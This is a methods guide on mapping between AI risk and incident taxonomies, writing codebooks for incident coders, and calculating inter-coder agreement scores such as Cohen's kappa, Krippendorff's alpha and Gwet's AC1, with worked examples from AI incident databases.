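The stored links do include relation types. In IBM's *AI Atlas Nexus Quickstart*, the software loads 556 risks and prints the record for "evasion attack", in which someone slightly alters the data sent to a model to make it produce wrong results. The record lists a broad match to NIST's "information security" and several related matches, including one to an entry from MIT's causal taxonomy. It lists no exact or close matches. These choices are sensible because evasion attacks are one of many kinds of security problem, and a causal category does not describe the type of attack.

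The page that people read can be less informative than the stored record. In the March 2025 version that Bagehorn and colleagues show, the entry for "hallucination" lists two items under "Related Risks". One is "Confabulation", from NIST. The other is "Overreliance", from version 1.1 of a list of the top ten risks for language-model applications by OWASP, a software security nonprofit. The page doesn't distinguish the two links, so a reader could easily take both as other names for hallucination.

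It is defensible to map NIST's "confabulation" to IBM's "hallucination" as a close match, but not as an exact match. Bagehorn and colleagues define hallucination in IBM's taxonomy as content that is inaccurate or untruthful with respect to the model's training data or input. NIST's 2024 profile for generative AI defines confabulation as false or erroneous content that a system presents with confidence, and includes output that strays from the prompt or contradicts the system's earlier output. Most incidents that fit one definition will fit the other, but some won't. If a chatbot gives a wrong answer and adds that it is unsure, the answer fits IBM's definition better than NIST's. If it confidently repeats a false claim from its training data, the answer fits NIST's definition but not a literal reading of IBM's, because it is faithful to the training data.

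OWASP's overreliance category covers people or systems that depend on a model's output without enough oversight. Hallucination and overreliance can each occur without the other. A lawyer who checks a chatbot's citations and finds an invented case has found a hallucination but has not relied on it. Golpayegani and colleagues describe VioGén, a Spanish system that estimates whether a victim of domestic violence will be attacked again. Police officers could raise its risk scores, but an audit found that they mostly trusted the scores despite warning signs. VioGén applies statistical models to a questionnaire, so it falls outside OWASP's list and does not hallucinate in IBM's sense, but the officers' behavior was still overreliance. The right relation between the two categories is "related", and an analyst should never add their counts as if they were one category.

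The next version of OWASP's list, published for 2025, replaces the overreliance category with "Misinformation", which it describes as having hallucination as a major cause and overreliance as a related problem. In MIT's domain taxonomy, the old category fits best under "overreliance and unsafe use", in the human-computer interaction domain. The new one fits best under "false or misleading information", in the misinformation domain. OWASP gave both categories the code LLM09, so a map that records the code without the version would now link to a different risk.

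IBM's documentation, *Preparing taxonomy mappings*, partly guards against this. Its label for OWASP's list includes the version number 2.0, but its label for the MIT repository gives only the website, not the version the mapper used.

A complete record of the two hallucination links might look like this. The relations are judgments based on the definitions above, not IBM's own entries.

| Field | Hallucination and Confabulation | Hallucination and Overreliance |
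|---|---|---|
| Versions | IBM, March 2025; NIST, 2024 | IBM, March 2025; OWASP 1.1 |
| Relation | Overlapping | Related |
| SKOS label | closeMatch | relatedMatch |
| Reason | Both cover false output, but only NIST's definition requires confident presentation | One concerns a model's output, the other people's dependence on it |
| Use in counts | Combine only after checking a sample | Keep separate |

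### Describing the parts of a risk: AIRO, VAIR and DPV

The hallucination case suggests checking whether two categories describe the same part of an event before comparing them. Golpayegani and colleagues provide terms for this check in their AI Risk Ontology (AIRO), a machine-readable model of an AI system and its risks. AIRO distinguishes the source of a risk, the risk itself, its direct consequence, its impact on people or society, and any measure that controls it. A companion, the Vocabulary of AI Risks (VAIR), adds specific terms to the model, including 118 purposes for using AI and 44 sources of risk.

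In the false alarm at Kenwood High School, for instance, the detector's unreliability was the risk source, the police response was a consequence, and the student's loss of liberty was the impact. A mapper who labels categories this way can see that a source and an impact will be related at best, even before comparing their definitions.

Building AIRO's shared vocabulary also took considerable interpretation. The AI Act defines risk as a combination of the probability and severity of harm. The international standard on risk vocabulary defines it as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, which can be positive. Golpayegani and colleagues could not adopt both, so they wrote a new definition limited to uncertainty that could cause harm. A company that follows the international standard may include opportunities in its risk register, but AIRO does not cover them.

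In 2026, Golpayegani and colleagues reported that both vocabularies had become part of the Data Privacy Vocabulary (DPV). A W3C community group maintains DPV and had developed it mainly for European data protection law. The group accepted the proposed terms by consensus, then created extensions for AI and for the AI Act. A company can therefore describe its personal data and its AI risks in one vocabulary, which should spare it some mapping. Golpayegani and colleagues analyzed 121 works that cite AIRO or VAIR and found that 22 reused AIRO, including IBM's work on the Nexus, but only two did so through DPV.

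Most of the evidence for the vocabularies concerns whether they can describe a case at all. Golpayegani and colleagues modeled three systems: VioGén, Uber's facial recognition check for drivers, and an invented program that watches students during online exams. The vocabularies fit all three, but their designers did the modeling, and the exercise was not meant to test whether two outsiders would describe the same system in the same way. A team that wants to use AIRO as a hub would have to test that itself.

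### When one category maps to several

Even in a careful mapping, a category often has no single counterpart. The best evidence comes from American hospitals, which switched from the ninth to the tenth revision of the International Classification of Diseases (in the US versions) on October 1, 2015. The codes are used for billing as well as statistics, so insurers and hospitals needed tables to convert one set to the other.

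Kusnoor, Blasingame and colleagues (2019), in *A narrative review of the impact of the transition to ICD-10*, report two studies of these conversions by Boyd and colleagues. Both used 2010 data from Illinois Medicaid, the state's public insurance program for people with low incomes. For 24,008 billing diagnoses, 36% of the mappings from old codes to new ones were convoluted, meaning ambiguous or complex. Of the procedures performed on 3,290 patients, 55% had convoluted mappings, 40% had simple ones and 5% had none.

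A convoluted mapping can be correct, but the old code doesn't determine which new code applies, so someone has to return to the patient's record or make an assumption. These percentages describe one state's patients and can't be applied to AI incidents. AI taxonomies have far fewer categories than hospital codes, which may reduce the number of convoluted mappings but also means that each one affects a larger share of the data. The new hospital codes were designed to replace the old ones, which usually isn't true of AI taxonomies, so two AI taxonomies written by different people for different purposes could easily match less well.

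Suppose a database has 100 incidents in category A, which maps to both X and Y in another taxonomy. With no further information, an analyst might report 50 incidents in X and 50 in Y. This even split is a strong assumption that nobody has checked, although it looks neutral.

The alternative is to draw 50 of the 100 incidents at random and code them again under the second taxonomy. If 40 go to X and 10 to Y, the estimate for X is

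100 × 40/50 = 80,

and the estimate for Y is 20. The even split would have understated X by 30 incidents and made Y two and a half times too large. The sample has a margin of error too. With 50 of the 100 incidents recoded, the true number in X could plausibly lie anywhere from the low 70s to the high 80s, but even the bottom of that range is far from 50.

This method estimates only totals. It doesn't show which of the 50 incidents outside the sample belong in X, so an analyst should not label them at random to match the estimates. It also assumes that each incident goes in exactly one of the two categories. If the second taxonomy allows several labels per incident, some incidents will count in both, and the estimates can add up to more than 100.

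The 80–20 split describes the incidents in that database at that time, and there is no reason to expect the same split elsewhere. Let A be a broad privacy category, X leaks of personal data, and Y systems that infer private facts about people. An archive of news reports might contain 80% leaks, because companies often have to disclose them. A database built from complaints about workplace monitoring might contain mostly inferences. If only 30 of its 100 privacy incidents were leaks, applying the archive's split would give 80 leaks, which is 50 too many.

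The same problem can arise within one database from year to year. Suppose A has 80 leaks again the next year, but inferences rise from 20 to 70, for a total of 150 incidents. The old split would put 120 in X and 30 in Y, so the analyst would report that both leaks and inferences had risen by half, when leaks had not risen and inferences had more than tripled. Under a fixed split, X and Y always rise and fall at the same rate as A, so the analyst cannot detect a change in the mix from these estimates. The team needs a fresh sample for each database, and for each period in which the kinds of incidents or the sources of reports may have changed.

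### Testing the map

The easiest way to test a map is to measure how well two independent mappers agree, but their agreement across all possible pairs is misleading. MIT's 24 subdomains and the OECD's 14 themes form 336 pairs, most of them unrelated. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that each mapper links 30 pairs and that 15 of these are the same. The mappers agree on those 15 links and on the 291 pairs that neither linked, so their overall agreement is 306 out of 336, or 91%. But they agree on only a third of the 45 pairs that at least one of them linked. The team should publish this second figure and report separately how often the mappers chose the same relation for the links they share. Scores that correct for chance agreement also help.

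If the mappers agree that two categories are linked but disagree over whether the relation is "equal" or "broader", one of the definitions probably has an unclear boundary. Scarfone and colleagues suggest reporting such ambiguities to the taxonomy's maintainers, who can fix them in the next version. It is a larger problem if both mappers mark many pairs as overlapping, because Scarfone and colleagues recommend set relations mainly for schemes with few overlaps. A team that finds many overlaps should consider recoding the incidents instead of mapping the categories.

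Mapping in both directions catches other mistakes. Scarfone and colleagues advise checking the pairs from B's side even when only a map from A to B is needed, because this sometimes reveals missed relations. Software can do part of the checking. If a category in A is marked as narrower than one in B, the reverse map must mark the B category as broader, and any pair that breaks this rule contains an error. Mapping from A to B and back can also show how much detail is lost. This would expose Eticas's overly generous match with MIT's privacy subdomain, because the return mapping covers more than leaks. But it won't reveal when a mapper has mistakenly called two categories equal, because each will still map back to the other.

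The team should then list every category in either taxonomy that has no match and count the incidents in each, because the number of unmatched categories doesn't show how much data the map leaves out. A map that covers 23 of 24 categories still leaves out a quarter of the incidents if the missing category holds that many.

The most convincing test uses incidents that people have coded under both taxonomies. The team applies the map to the codes from taxonomy A and checks how often the result matches the code a person assigned under taxonomy B. *Risk and Response in Large Language Models* (Harandizadeh, Salinas and Morstatter, 2024) ran this kind of test on 38,961 conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into harmful answers. A program grouped the conversations into 38 topics. The researchers linked each topic by hand to one of the dataset's tags, then linked the tags to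 a second taxonomy with five broad areas of risk. For example, a topic about cocaine went to "Making & Smuggling Drugs", then to "Illegal Drugs and Substances", and finally to malicious uses.

People had tagged only 742 of the conversations, and Harandizadeh and colleagues used these tags to check the result. Agreement was high for malicious uses, information hazards, and discrimination and hateful content. It was poor for misinformation and for harms from interacting with chatbots, so they dropped both areas from the rest of their analysis. They were right to do so, and a single average over all five areas would have hidden the poor agreement. The program had also assigned no topic to 11,365 conversations (29%), so these were not mapped to the second taxonomy.

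Harandizadeh and colleagues used the same table to convert both the topics and the human tags to the five risk areas before comparing the program's results with the human tags. Others should avoid this, because if the table put a tag in the wrong area, both sides of the comparison would be wrong in the same way and the agreement would still look high. The test could therefore expose bad topics and bad links from topics to tags, but not bad links from tags to risk areas. To test those links, someone would have to read the conversations and assign the five areas without using the table.

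Such a test needs more incidents than most teams expect. The ten incidents in the MIT pilot were enough to reveal problems with the instructions but far too few to test links for 24 subdomains. A random sample will also contain few incidents from rare categories, so a team should draw some from every category it plans to report, and more from categories whose incidents split among several categories in the other taxonomy.

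The map and the human codes may differ because the map is wrong or because coders disagree about how to apply taxonomy B. To check, the team should have at least two people independently code part of the sample under B. If their codes differ from each other about as often as they differ from the map's, changing the map won't help, and the team should work on the coding instructions first.

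## Writing coding instructions and organising the coders

Two people can accept the same definition of a category and still code an incident differently. One may have read a later article, treated a different harm as the main one, or guessed at something the reports left out. In addition to category definitions, a codebook therefore needs rules for which sources to use, how to choose the main harm, and what to do when information is missing, all written before coding starts.

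### Choosing what to code

Coders can classify a single news report, the event that several reports describe, or a series of events. The AI Incident Database groups reports by event, and Atherton and McGregor instruct its editors to add a later lawsuit or official inquiry to the existing incident. A team that codes incidents should give every coder the same reports. Otherwise, coders will sometimes disagree because they read different reports rather than because they understood the categories differently.

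Some incidents contain many events. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 349* concerns Evolv, a company that sells AI weapons scanners to schools. The entry combines allegedly misleading marketing, frequent false alarms and the stabbing of a student in October 2022 with a knife that a scanner had missed. A coder who could choose only one type of harm could justify either financial loss or physical injury. The database's *Weapons detection system* page dates the incident March 22, 2022, so a plot of injuries by incident date would place the stabbing seven months too early. The OECD's monitor gives the stabbing its own entry, *AI Weapons Scanner Fails to Detect Knife, Leading to School Stabbing Incident* (2023).

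The database's editors have often met this problem. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) describes several kinds of incidents that lack a clear boundary. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the authorities wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. It is unclear when the faulty part of the system was first used or when the harm ended, and each family's case could count as a separate incident. Sometimes a system fails in the same way so often that reports cover the cases only as a group, as with a US investigation that followed more than a dozen fatal crashes involving Tesla's Autopilot. Other harms appear only across a population. YouTube allegedly recommended election-fraud videos more often to people who already doubted the result, but it is hard to identify a particular viewer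 who was harmed.

Atherton and McGregor now let editors keep one record for a campaign and another for an event within it if the event has, for example, its own date, victim or consequence. This makes both easier to find, but a team that codes both records will count the event twice. The codebook should state whether the totals count campaigns or the events within them. Coders who think an incident needs splitting should flag it and let one person decide, because coders who split incidents differently no longer have the same items to compare.

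### One category or several

If coders give each incident one category, the totals add up to the number of incidents, but coders must make some arbitrary choices. If they can give several, the totals exceed the number of incidents, sometimes by a lot. In early work on the Goals, Methods and Failures (GMF) scheme, annotators recorded an average of 3.78 technical causes per incident. CSET, the Georgetown research center, has tried both approaches. Under its first scheme, described on the AI Incident Database's *CSETv0* page, coders recorded the primary economic sector in which the system operated. Under its second, they could record several sectors.

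A team can get both kinds of count by asking coders to mark every category that applies and then pick a primary one under a written rule. "Most relevant", the standard MIT's reviewers used for the risk repository, is too vague. "The most severe harm that occurred" and "the earliest failure in the chain" are more definite, although they will often select different categories. The team should then keep the same rule, because changing how coders select the primary category can alter the totals by itself, as health statisticians found with pneumonia deaths.

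### "Other", "unclear" and guesses

The codebook should define "other" and "unclear" separately, or coders will use them for incompatible reasons. Coders should choose "other" when the reports contain the necessary facts but no category fits, and "unclear" when those facts are missing or contradictory. If coders often choose "other", the scheme probably needs a new category, but adding one won't help if they often choose "unclear".

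"Unclear" answers can make a count much less precise. One field in CSET's first scheme recorded whether an incident had caused harm or was a near miss. Of 100 incidents, annotators marked 41 as harm, 15 as near misses and 44 as unclear. Even if every definite answer was correct, the true number of harmful incidents could be anywhere from 41 to 85.

In the second scheme, many fields offer "maybe" instead. According to the field definitions in the AI Incident Database's *CSETv1_Annotator-3*, "maybe" can mean that the reports contain too little information to tell whether a company had deployed the system. In the field for AI involvement, it also covers systems that annotators find hard to distinguish from ordinary automation. Better reporting could supply the missing information, but distinguishing AI from automation would require a sharper definition of AI.

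An empty cell on a coding sheet is ambiguous too, because it could mean that the coder found no clear answer or that nobody checked. Coders should enter "unclear" in the first case. Atherton and McGregor instead discourage "Unknown" tags and prefer editors to leave out a name they can't support. This suits a searchable archive, where such tags distort the counts for companies and other parties.

The codebook must also specify when coders may guess. CSET's rules differ by field. Annotators may estimate the year or month of an incident if the reports give a basis for it, and they mark the date as estimated. They may also record a likely type of input data that no report mentions. But they may mark discrimination only on clear evidence, not just because they expect it. Without that rule, annotators who expect facial recognition to be biased could mark bias in every case that involves it, even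 where the reports don't show any.

### From a draft to a consensus label

Hoffmann and Frase (2023), in *Adding Structure to AI Harm*, recommend that teams define their categories, document them with examples and edge cases, apply them to representative incidents, refine them and repeat. A team that also wants to know whether its codebook works needs a few more steps:

1. Draft the definitions and rules after reading real incidents.
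2. Pilot the draft by having at least two coders apply it separately to a varied sample.
3. Compare their answers, revise the codebook and try it on new incidents until only minor changes remain.
4. Freeze the codebook and give it a version number and date.
5. Have the coders independently code a fresh random sample.
6. Measure agreement on those answers and save them.
7. Discuss the disagreements and settle on consensus labels.

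The sample in step 5 has to contain new incidents because the coders will remember what they decided about the pilot incidents. If someone changes a rule after the freeze, the team should recode any earlier incidents that the change affects.

A pilot should produce written boundary cases as well as better definitions. Hoffmann and Frase describe an automatic camera at a Scottish soccer match that kept mistaking a referee's bald head for the ball. Some people might call this an inconvenience, while others might argue that the referee or the fans suffered emotional distress. A useful codebook entry would give the facts, the decision and the reason, then name a fact that would reverse the decision, such as a report that the referee had sought treatment for distress. Coders can then apply the same reasoning to unrelated cases.

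A pilot can also catch plain mistakes in the instructions. One CSET field records whether developers or researchers tested a system in operational conditions. Under the published definition, annotators should answer both "yes" and "no" for a test in controlled conditions, while a test in operational conditions fits neither answer and falls under "maybe". Two conscientious annotators could easily disagree because of this definition.

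*Toward Scalable Assessment of Undergraduate Reflective Practice* (Webb, McColley and colleagues, 2026) shows how revising a codebook can affect agreement between coders. Two researchers coded 92 pieces of students' reflective writing and often disagreed about passages on group work. When students wrote "we", one researcher would choose "personal connection" and the other "connection with others", because the codebook had no category for shared experience. The researchers added that category, narrowed the two old ones and coded 44 new responses. The share of identical answers rose from 74% to 91% on the most basic level of "connection with others", but fell from 91% to 81% on the same level of another category, academic discipline. The new responses came partly from a program that wasn't in the first sample, so the revision may not explain all of either change. The researchers still needed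 to discuss their disagreements, because an agreement score alone would not have revealed which category was missing.

Agreement measured after such a discussion is not evidence of reliability. A codebook is reliable if different people who use it independently reach the same answers. Suppose two coders agree on 6 of 10 incidents, then talk until they agree on all 10. They would have reached full agreement with a good codebook or a bad one. One coder may have noticed a fact that the other missed, or may simply be more senior or more stubborn. A third coder who wasn't part of the discussion has only the codebook, so the initial 6 out of 10 is the evidence of how well it works.

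Consensus labels are still valuable because two people who compare their reasons often reach a better answer than either did alone. The MIT AI Risk Initiative used them in its pilot as the standard for judging language models. The team should publish the agreement score from before the discussion and use the labels the coders agree on during it.

### How CSET and GMF organize the work

CSET follows much of this order. Two annotators independently classify each incident, a colleague reviews their work, and CSET checks a random selection before publication. The AI Incident Database's description of this process does not include the annotators' rate of agreement before review. Review and random checks catch careless mistakes, but they are less likely to catch a misunderstanding that the reviewer shares.

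CSET's best idea is to divide one difficult judgment into several easier ones. Its definition of AI harm has four elements: an entity, a harm or risk of harm that the entity experienced, an AI system, and a direct link between the harm and the system's behavior. Annotators answer separate questions about each element before they make an overall assessment, so if two annotators reach different conclusions, the team can see which element they disagreed about. The definition also has a large effect on the counts. The AI Incident Database's *CSETv1 Charts* show 82 annotated incidents in the information and communication sector, but only 59 of them meet the definition.

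GMF is harder to apply, because outsiders seldom know why an AI system failed. Pittaras and McGregor, in *A Taxonomic System for Failure Cause Analysis of Open Source AI Incidents*, set out a procedure for making informed guesses. The annotator starts with the system's goal, which is nearly always clear from the reports, and looks up earlier incidents in which a system had the same goal. The annotator then uses the labels on those incidents, along with expert knowledge, to infer the likely technology and then the likely technical cause.

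In their example, Facebook's software mistranslated a Palestinian man's "good morning" as "attack them", and Israeli police arrested him. The annotator identifies the software's goal as translation and finds earlier incidents that involved translation errors. One report also mentions that Arabic's many dialects make it hard to translate by machine. From this evidence, the annotator infers causes such as limited training data.

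Annotators mark each label as "known" or "potential", link it to a passage in a report and explain their reasoning. In the first 41 incidents, 51% of the labels were "potential". This figure covers goals, technologies and causes together. The goals are nearly always known, so the share of "potential" labels was probably higher among the causes. An analyst who counts causes without these markers will present many guesses as facts.

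In this procedure, annotators consult the labels on similar incidents, and Pittaras and McGregor also planned to show new annotators other people's labels. This helps when reports contain little detail, but the annotators' answers are no longer independent, which makes their agreement harder to interpret. An early misdiagnosis could also spread to later incidents with the same goal and make one cause look more common than it is. To avoid this, annotators could record a first answer before opening anyone else's labels.

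Some incidents involve no technical failure. For example, a person who makes a deepfake to deceive voters may be using a tool that works as its developers intended. Paeth and colleagues conclude that annotators need not apply GMF to such incidents. The codebook should provide a "not applicable" answer for them, so that analysts don't mistake them for failures with unknown causes.

The AI Incident Database's *RAIC AIID Taxonomy Policy* (2025) sets standards for new schemes. Definitions should be clear enough to resolve disputes, and contributors should document how they developed their categories. The policy strongly encourages guidance or examples for coders. It also favors peer review, schemes that can be mapped to other major taxonomies, and organizations that will keep applying their scheme to new incidents. CSET would no longer meet that last preference because it annotated nearly 300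 incidents between June 2022 and June 2024 and then stopped. The standards do not include an agreement score, although one would be the most direct evidence that the definitions resolve disputes.

### Coding the false alarm under written rules

The short set of invented rules below shows what a codebook can and can't settle. The codes come from applying these rules to the false alarm at Kenwood High School, where a detector flagged a bag of chips as a gun.

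| Question | Rule | Code |
|---|---|---|
| What is the item? | Code everything from the first alert to the end of the police search as one event | One incident |
| Who or what caused it? | Choose the source of the first false output or wrong action, even if the system worked as designed; list later errors as contributing factors | AI, with human error as a contributing factor |
| Was there physical harm? | Answer "yes" only if a report describes a bodily injury | No |
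| Did the system treat groups unequally? | Answer "yes" only on evidence about this system; answer "unclear" if a report merely raises the possibility | Unclear |
| What was the technical cause? | Name a cause only if the reports establish it | Unclear |

Without the rule on who or what caused the event, some coders would choose "AI" and others would choose "human" because of the principal's response to a canceled alert. The rule requires them all to choose "AI", because the detector's output was false and came first. The phrase "even if the system worked as designed" is necessary because the company maintained that it had.

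No coding rule can settle the technical cause. One coder might accept the company's explanation of the error and call it a robustness failure. Another might suspect that the company deliberately set the detector to flag doubtful images for people to check, in which case the alert was an expected result of that setting. To decide between them, a coder would need to know the alert threshold and how strongly the image matched a gun, and the company's explanation includes neither. The codebook could instruct everyone to assume a robustness failure, but the coders would then agree without knowing any more about the cause.

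The Evolv case shows that such settings matter. According to Gizmodo, the Federal Trade Commission's complaint said the school district made its scanners more sensitive after the stabbing, which doubled the rate of false alarms. The cause of the missed knife is also open to dispute. In the BBC's *AI scanner used in hundreds of US schools misses knives*, the district's superintendent said an investigation had found that the system "was not designed to detect knives". If so, the mistake was to rely on it to find them.

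More reporting would fill only some of these gaps. Paeth and colleagues distinguish facts that outsiders don't have from facts that nobody can recover, for instance because someone destroyed the system's logs. They expect missing information to remain a problem even where the law requires companies to report incidents.

### What tight rules cost

The rule that settled the Kenwood disagreement would lead coders to choose "AI" for almost every false alarm, because the detector's output almost always comes first. At a Florida middle school, a detector mistook a clarinet for a gun and automatically triggered a lockdown, according to the OECD's *AI Weapon Detector Triggers False Lockdown at Florida School* (2025). At Kenwood, people had reviewed the alert and canceled it before the police arrived. Both events get the same primary code, although the schools would need to fix different things to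 prevent a repeat. Coders would agree very closely, but the field would be less valid, meaning that it would capture less of what the team wanted to know. The list of contributing factors recovers some of the lost information if analysts use it.

CSET faced the same trade-off over intangible harms, which nobody can observe directly. Hoffmann and Frase report that annotators disagreed about these more often than about tangible harms such as injuries and financial losses. CSET's second scheme therefore covers only three kinds of intangible harm: harmful content, unequal treatment and violations of rights. CSET chose these partly because annotators could assess them with enough certainty. It also stopped separating intangible harms that had occurred from those that might occur, because the reports often lacked the detail needed to tell them apart.

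These decisions were reasonable for a team that had to work from news reports, but they left out psychological harm and privacy violations that don't fit the other categories. CSET's annotators could code the Kenwood student's detention as a violation of his rights but would have no category for his fear. The MIT AI Risk Initiative based ten of its tracker's harm categories on CSET's scheme and added three more, including psychological harm.

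Fixed categories can also exclude what coders consider important. *Just a Strange Pic* (2025) analyzed 5,372 comments from people who had rated the safety of AI-generated images. The raters consistently gave moral, emotional and contextual reasons that went beyond the safety categories. A stricter codebook could have made their ratings more uniform by telling them to ignore those reasons, but the ratings would have represented their views less well. Paeth and colleagues found that better definitions and examples reduced the variation between CSET's annotators but did not eliminate it, partly because their cultural and personal experiences differ.

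CSET's *AI Incident Collection* describes a similar tension between data that are easy to analyze and data with enough context to be meaningful. A team can collect both. Coders can follow tight rules in the fields the team plans to count, and use a notes field to explain any code they think misrepresents the event. If several coders independently object to the same rule, the team should reconsider it in the next version, even if their codes agree perfectly.

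## Calculating agreement between coders

After two coders have independently coded the same sample of incidents, the most obvious measure of their agreement is the share of incidents to which they gave the same code. This share can be badly misleading when a category is rare, and most other agreement scores are attempts to improve on it.

In *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues, 2026), two annotators labeled 300 records of how companies, courts and others responded to AI incidents. They could give each record up to five of 32 categories, so in effect they answered a yes-or-no question about each category for every record.

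| Category | Both annotators (a) | Annotator 1 only (b) | Annotator 2 only (c) | Neither (d) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access Management | 34 | 5 | 18 | 243 |
| Conflict of Interest Protections | 1 | 2 | 7 | 290 |

### Percent agreement and Cohen's kappa

If N is the number of records, percent agreement is

(a + d) / N.

This gives 277/300 = 0.923 for Access Management and 291/300 = 0.970 for Conflict of Interest Protections. The conflict category has the higher agreement even though the annotators agreed on only one of the ten records that at least one of them placed in it. The other 290 matches are records to which neither annotator gave the category.

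Hayes and Krippendorff (2007) point out in *Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data* that percent agreement also depends on the number of categories. Two coders choosing at random would agree half the time with two categories, but only about 4% of the time with MIT's 24 subdomains. Agreement of 60% is therefore only slightly better than chance with two categories, but far better than chance with 24.

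Cohen's kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement that chance would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Chance agreement here means the agreement two coders would reach if each used every category as often as they actually did, but without looking at the incidents. To calculate it, multiply coder 1's share of codes in a category by coder 2's share, and add up the results for all categories. For Access Management, annotator 1 answered "yes" for 39 records (13.0%) and annotator 2 for 52 (17.3%), so

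chance agreement = 0.130 × 0.173 + 0.870 × 0.827 = 0.742,

kappa = (0.923 − 0.742) / (1 − 0.742) = 0.70.

For Conflict of Interest Protections, the annotators answered "yes" for 3 records (1.0%) and 8 records (2.7%), so

chance agreement = 0.010 × 0.027 + 0.990 × 0.973 = 0.964,

kappa = (0.970 − 0.964) / (1 − 0.964) = 0.17.

In the conflict category, the annotators would agree by chance on about 289 of the 300 records. They could exceed that by at most 11 records, and they exceeded it by about two. In Access Management, they would agree by chance on about 223 records, and they exceeded that by 54 out of a possible 77.

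Kappa can be zero or undefined despite high agreement when a coder never uses a category. In a study of students' reflective writing, Webb and colleagues report two codes with agreement of 91% and 96% and a kappa of exactly zero. At such high agreement, kappa can be zero only if one coder never used the code. If neither coder uses a category, they agree perfectly, but kappa is undefined because the formula divides zero by zero. A team should report such a category as untested rather than give it a score of 1.

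### Krippendorff's alpha for several coders and missing codes

Cohen's kappa works only for two coders who have both coded every item. Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to three or more, but each item must have the same number of codes. Krippendorff's alpha works for any number of coders and allows gaps, which makes it the practical choice for a team whose members each code part of a large sample. It starts from disagreement:

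alpha = 1 − observed disagreement / expected disagreement.

To find the expected disagreement, put all the codes from all the coders in one pool and work out how often two codes drawn from it would differ. Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff’s Alpha-Reliability*, gives a short form for two coders, a yes-or-no question and no gaps:

alpha = 1 − (n − 1) × (b + c) / (number of "yes" codes × number of "no" codes),

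where n is the total number of codes, or twice the number of items. For Conflict of Interest Protections, this is 1 − 599 × 9 / (11 × 589) = 0.17, the same as kappa to two decimal places.

With more coders, the calculation compares every pair of codes on each item and weights the pairs so that each code counts once. Krippendorff works through an example in which four coders sort 12 items into five categories and leave out 7 of the 48 possible codes. One item has only one code, which cannot be paired, so the calculation uses the other 40. The observed disagreement is 0.20 and the expected disagreement is 0.78, so alpha is 1 − 0.20/0.78 = 0.74.

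Alpha and Cohen's kappa are usually close when there are two coders and no missing data, but they can differ when one coder uses a category much more than the other. They are therefore not mathematically equivalent in this setting, although *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026), a guide to choosing agreement scores, describes them that way. Suppose two coders both answer "yes" for 30 incidents out of 100, both answer "no" for 30, and disagree about 40. If the disagreements split evenly, each coder has 50 "yes" answers and kappa is 0.20. If coder 1 says "yes" in all 40 disagreements, the coders have 70 and 30 "yes" answers and kappa rises to 0.31. Alpha is 0.20 in both cases.

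Hayes and Krippendorff object that kappa can score coders higher when their disagreements are one-sided than when they go both ways. This is a problem for anyone who counts incidents, because one-sided disagreements skew a total more than disagreements that go both ways, which partly cancel out.

### Ordered categories

Kappa and the basic form of alpha treat every disagreement as equally bad. That makes sense for areas of risk, but not for a severity scale, where "low" and "medium" are closer than "low" and "high". Weighted kappa gives larger disagreements more weight. In the quadratic version, the weight is

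(steps apart)² / (number of levels − 1)²,

and the score is

weighted kappa = 1 − weighted observed disagreement / weighted chance disagreement.

In this invented example, two coders rate the severity of 100 incidents.

| | Coder 2: low | Coder 2: medium | Coder 2: high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coder 1: low | 40 | 12 | 0 |
| Coder 1: medium | 12 | 20 | 3 |
| Coder 1: high | 0 | 3 | 10 |

The coders agree on 70 incidents and are one step apart on the other 30. One step has a weight of 1/4, so the weighted observed disagreement is 30 × 1/4 = 7.5. By chance, 45.5 incidents would be one step apart and 13.5 would be two steps apart, so the weighted chance disagreement is 45.5 × 1/4 + 13.5 × 1 = 24.9. Quadratic weighted kappa is therefore 1 − 7.5/24.9 = 0.70, compared with 0.49 for ordinary kappa. Linear weights, which grow in proportion to the number of steps, would give 0.59. A team should choose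 the weights before it sees the data and name them in its report, because "kappa" could refer to any of these three numbers.

Ordinal alpha can be used with more than two coders or incomplete data. Hayes and Krippendorff had five people rate how 40 newspaper articles described a political candidate, on a four-point scale from sure loser to likely winner. Ordinal alpha was 0.76. Ignoring the order of the ratings lowered alpha to 0.48, because most disagreements were only one step apart.

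"Unclear" is not a level of severity, so giving it a number would distort weighted kappa. The team can first measure how well coders agree on whether the reports allow a severity rating, then calculate weighted kappa for the incidents that both coders rated.

### Several labels per incident

If coders can give an incident several labels, they will often agree in part. The Jaccard index measures the overlap for one incident:

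Jaccard index = labels that both coders gave / labels that at least one coder gave.

Suppose coder 1 labels the harm in the Kenwood false alarm as psychological and as a violation of human rights, and coder 2 gives the same two labels plus physical harm. They share two of the three labels, so the index is 0.67.

The index can be summarized over many incidents in two ways. The mean index averages the incidents' scores, so every incident counts equally. The pooled index divides the total number of shared labels by the sum of each incident's distinct labels, so incidents with many labels count more. If coders agree on the only label for one incident and on two of six labels for another, the mean is 0.67 and the pooled index is 0.43. Popchanovska and colleagues report both. They also score a record as 1 if neither coder gave it a label, which is reasonable but would raise the mean considerably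 in an archive where most records have no labels.

The index doesn't correct for chance or show which labels the coders disagreed on. A team that uses it should also treat each label as a yes-or-no question and calculate an agreement score for each one, as in the table of 300 records.

### Why scores diverge for rare categories

*Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement* (Gwet, 2008) attributes low kappas such as the 0.17 for Conflict of Interest Protections to a flaw in kappa. In one example, two raters judge whether 125 people have a trait. They agree on 118, or 94%, but Scott's pi, which is closely related to kappa, is −0.03. Gwet calls this result counterintuitive and proposes a different score, AC1.

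AC1 has the same form as kappa but a different chance term. Gwet assumes that raters guess only some of the time and are right whenever they don't guess. Two raters agree half the time when at least one of them is guessing between "yes" and "no". He estimates the amount of guessing from how evenly the answers are spread, on the reasoning that pure guesswork would produce a 50–50 split. For a yes-or-no question, this leads to

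chance agreement = 2 × p × (1 − p),

where p is the average of the two coders' shares of "yes" answers. With q categories, the term is the sum of p × (1 − p) over all of them, divided by q − 1. For Conflict of Interest Protections, p is 11/600, or 0.0183, so

chance agreement = 2 × 0.0183 × 0.9817 = 0.036,

AC1 = (0.970 − 0.036) / (1 − 0.036) = 0.97.

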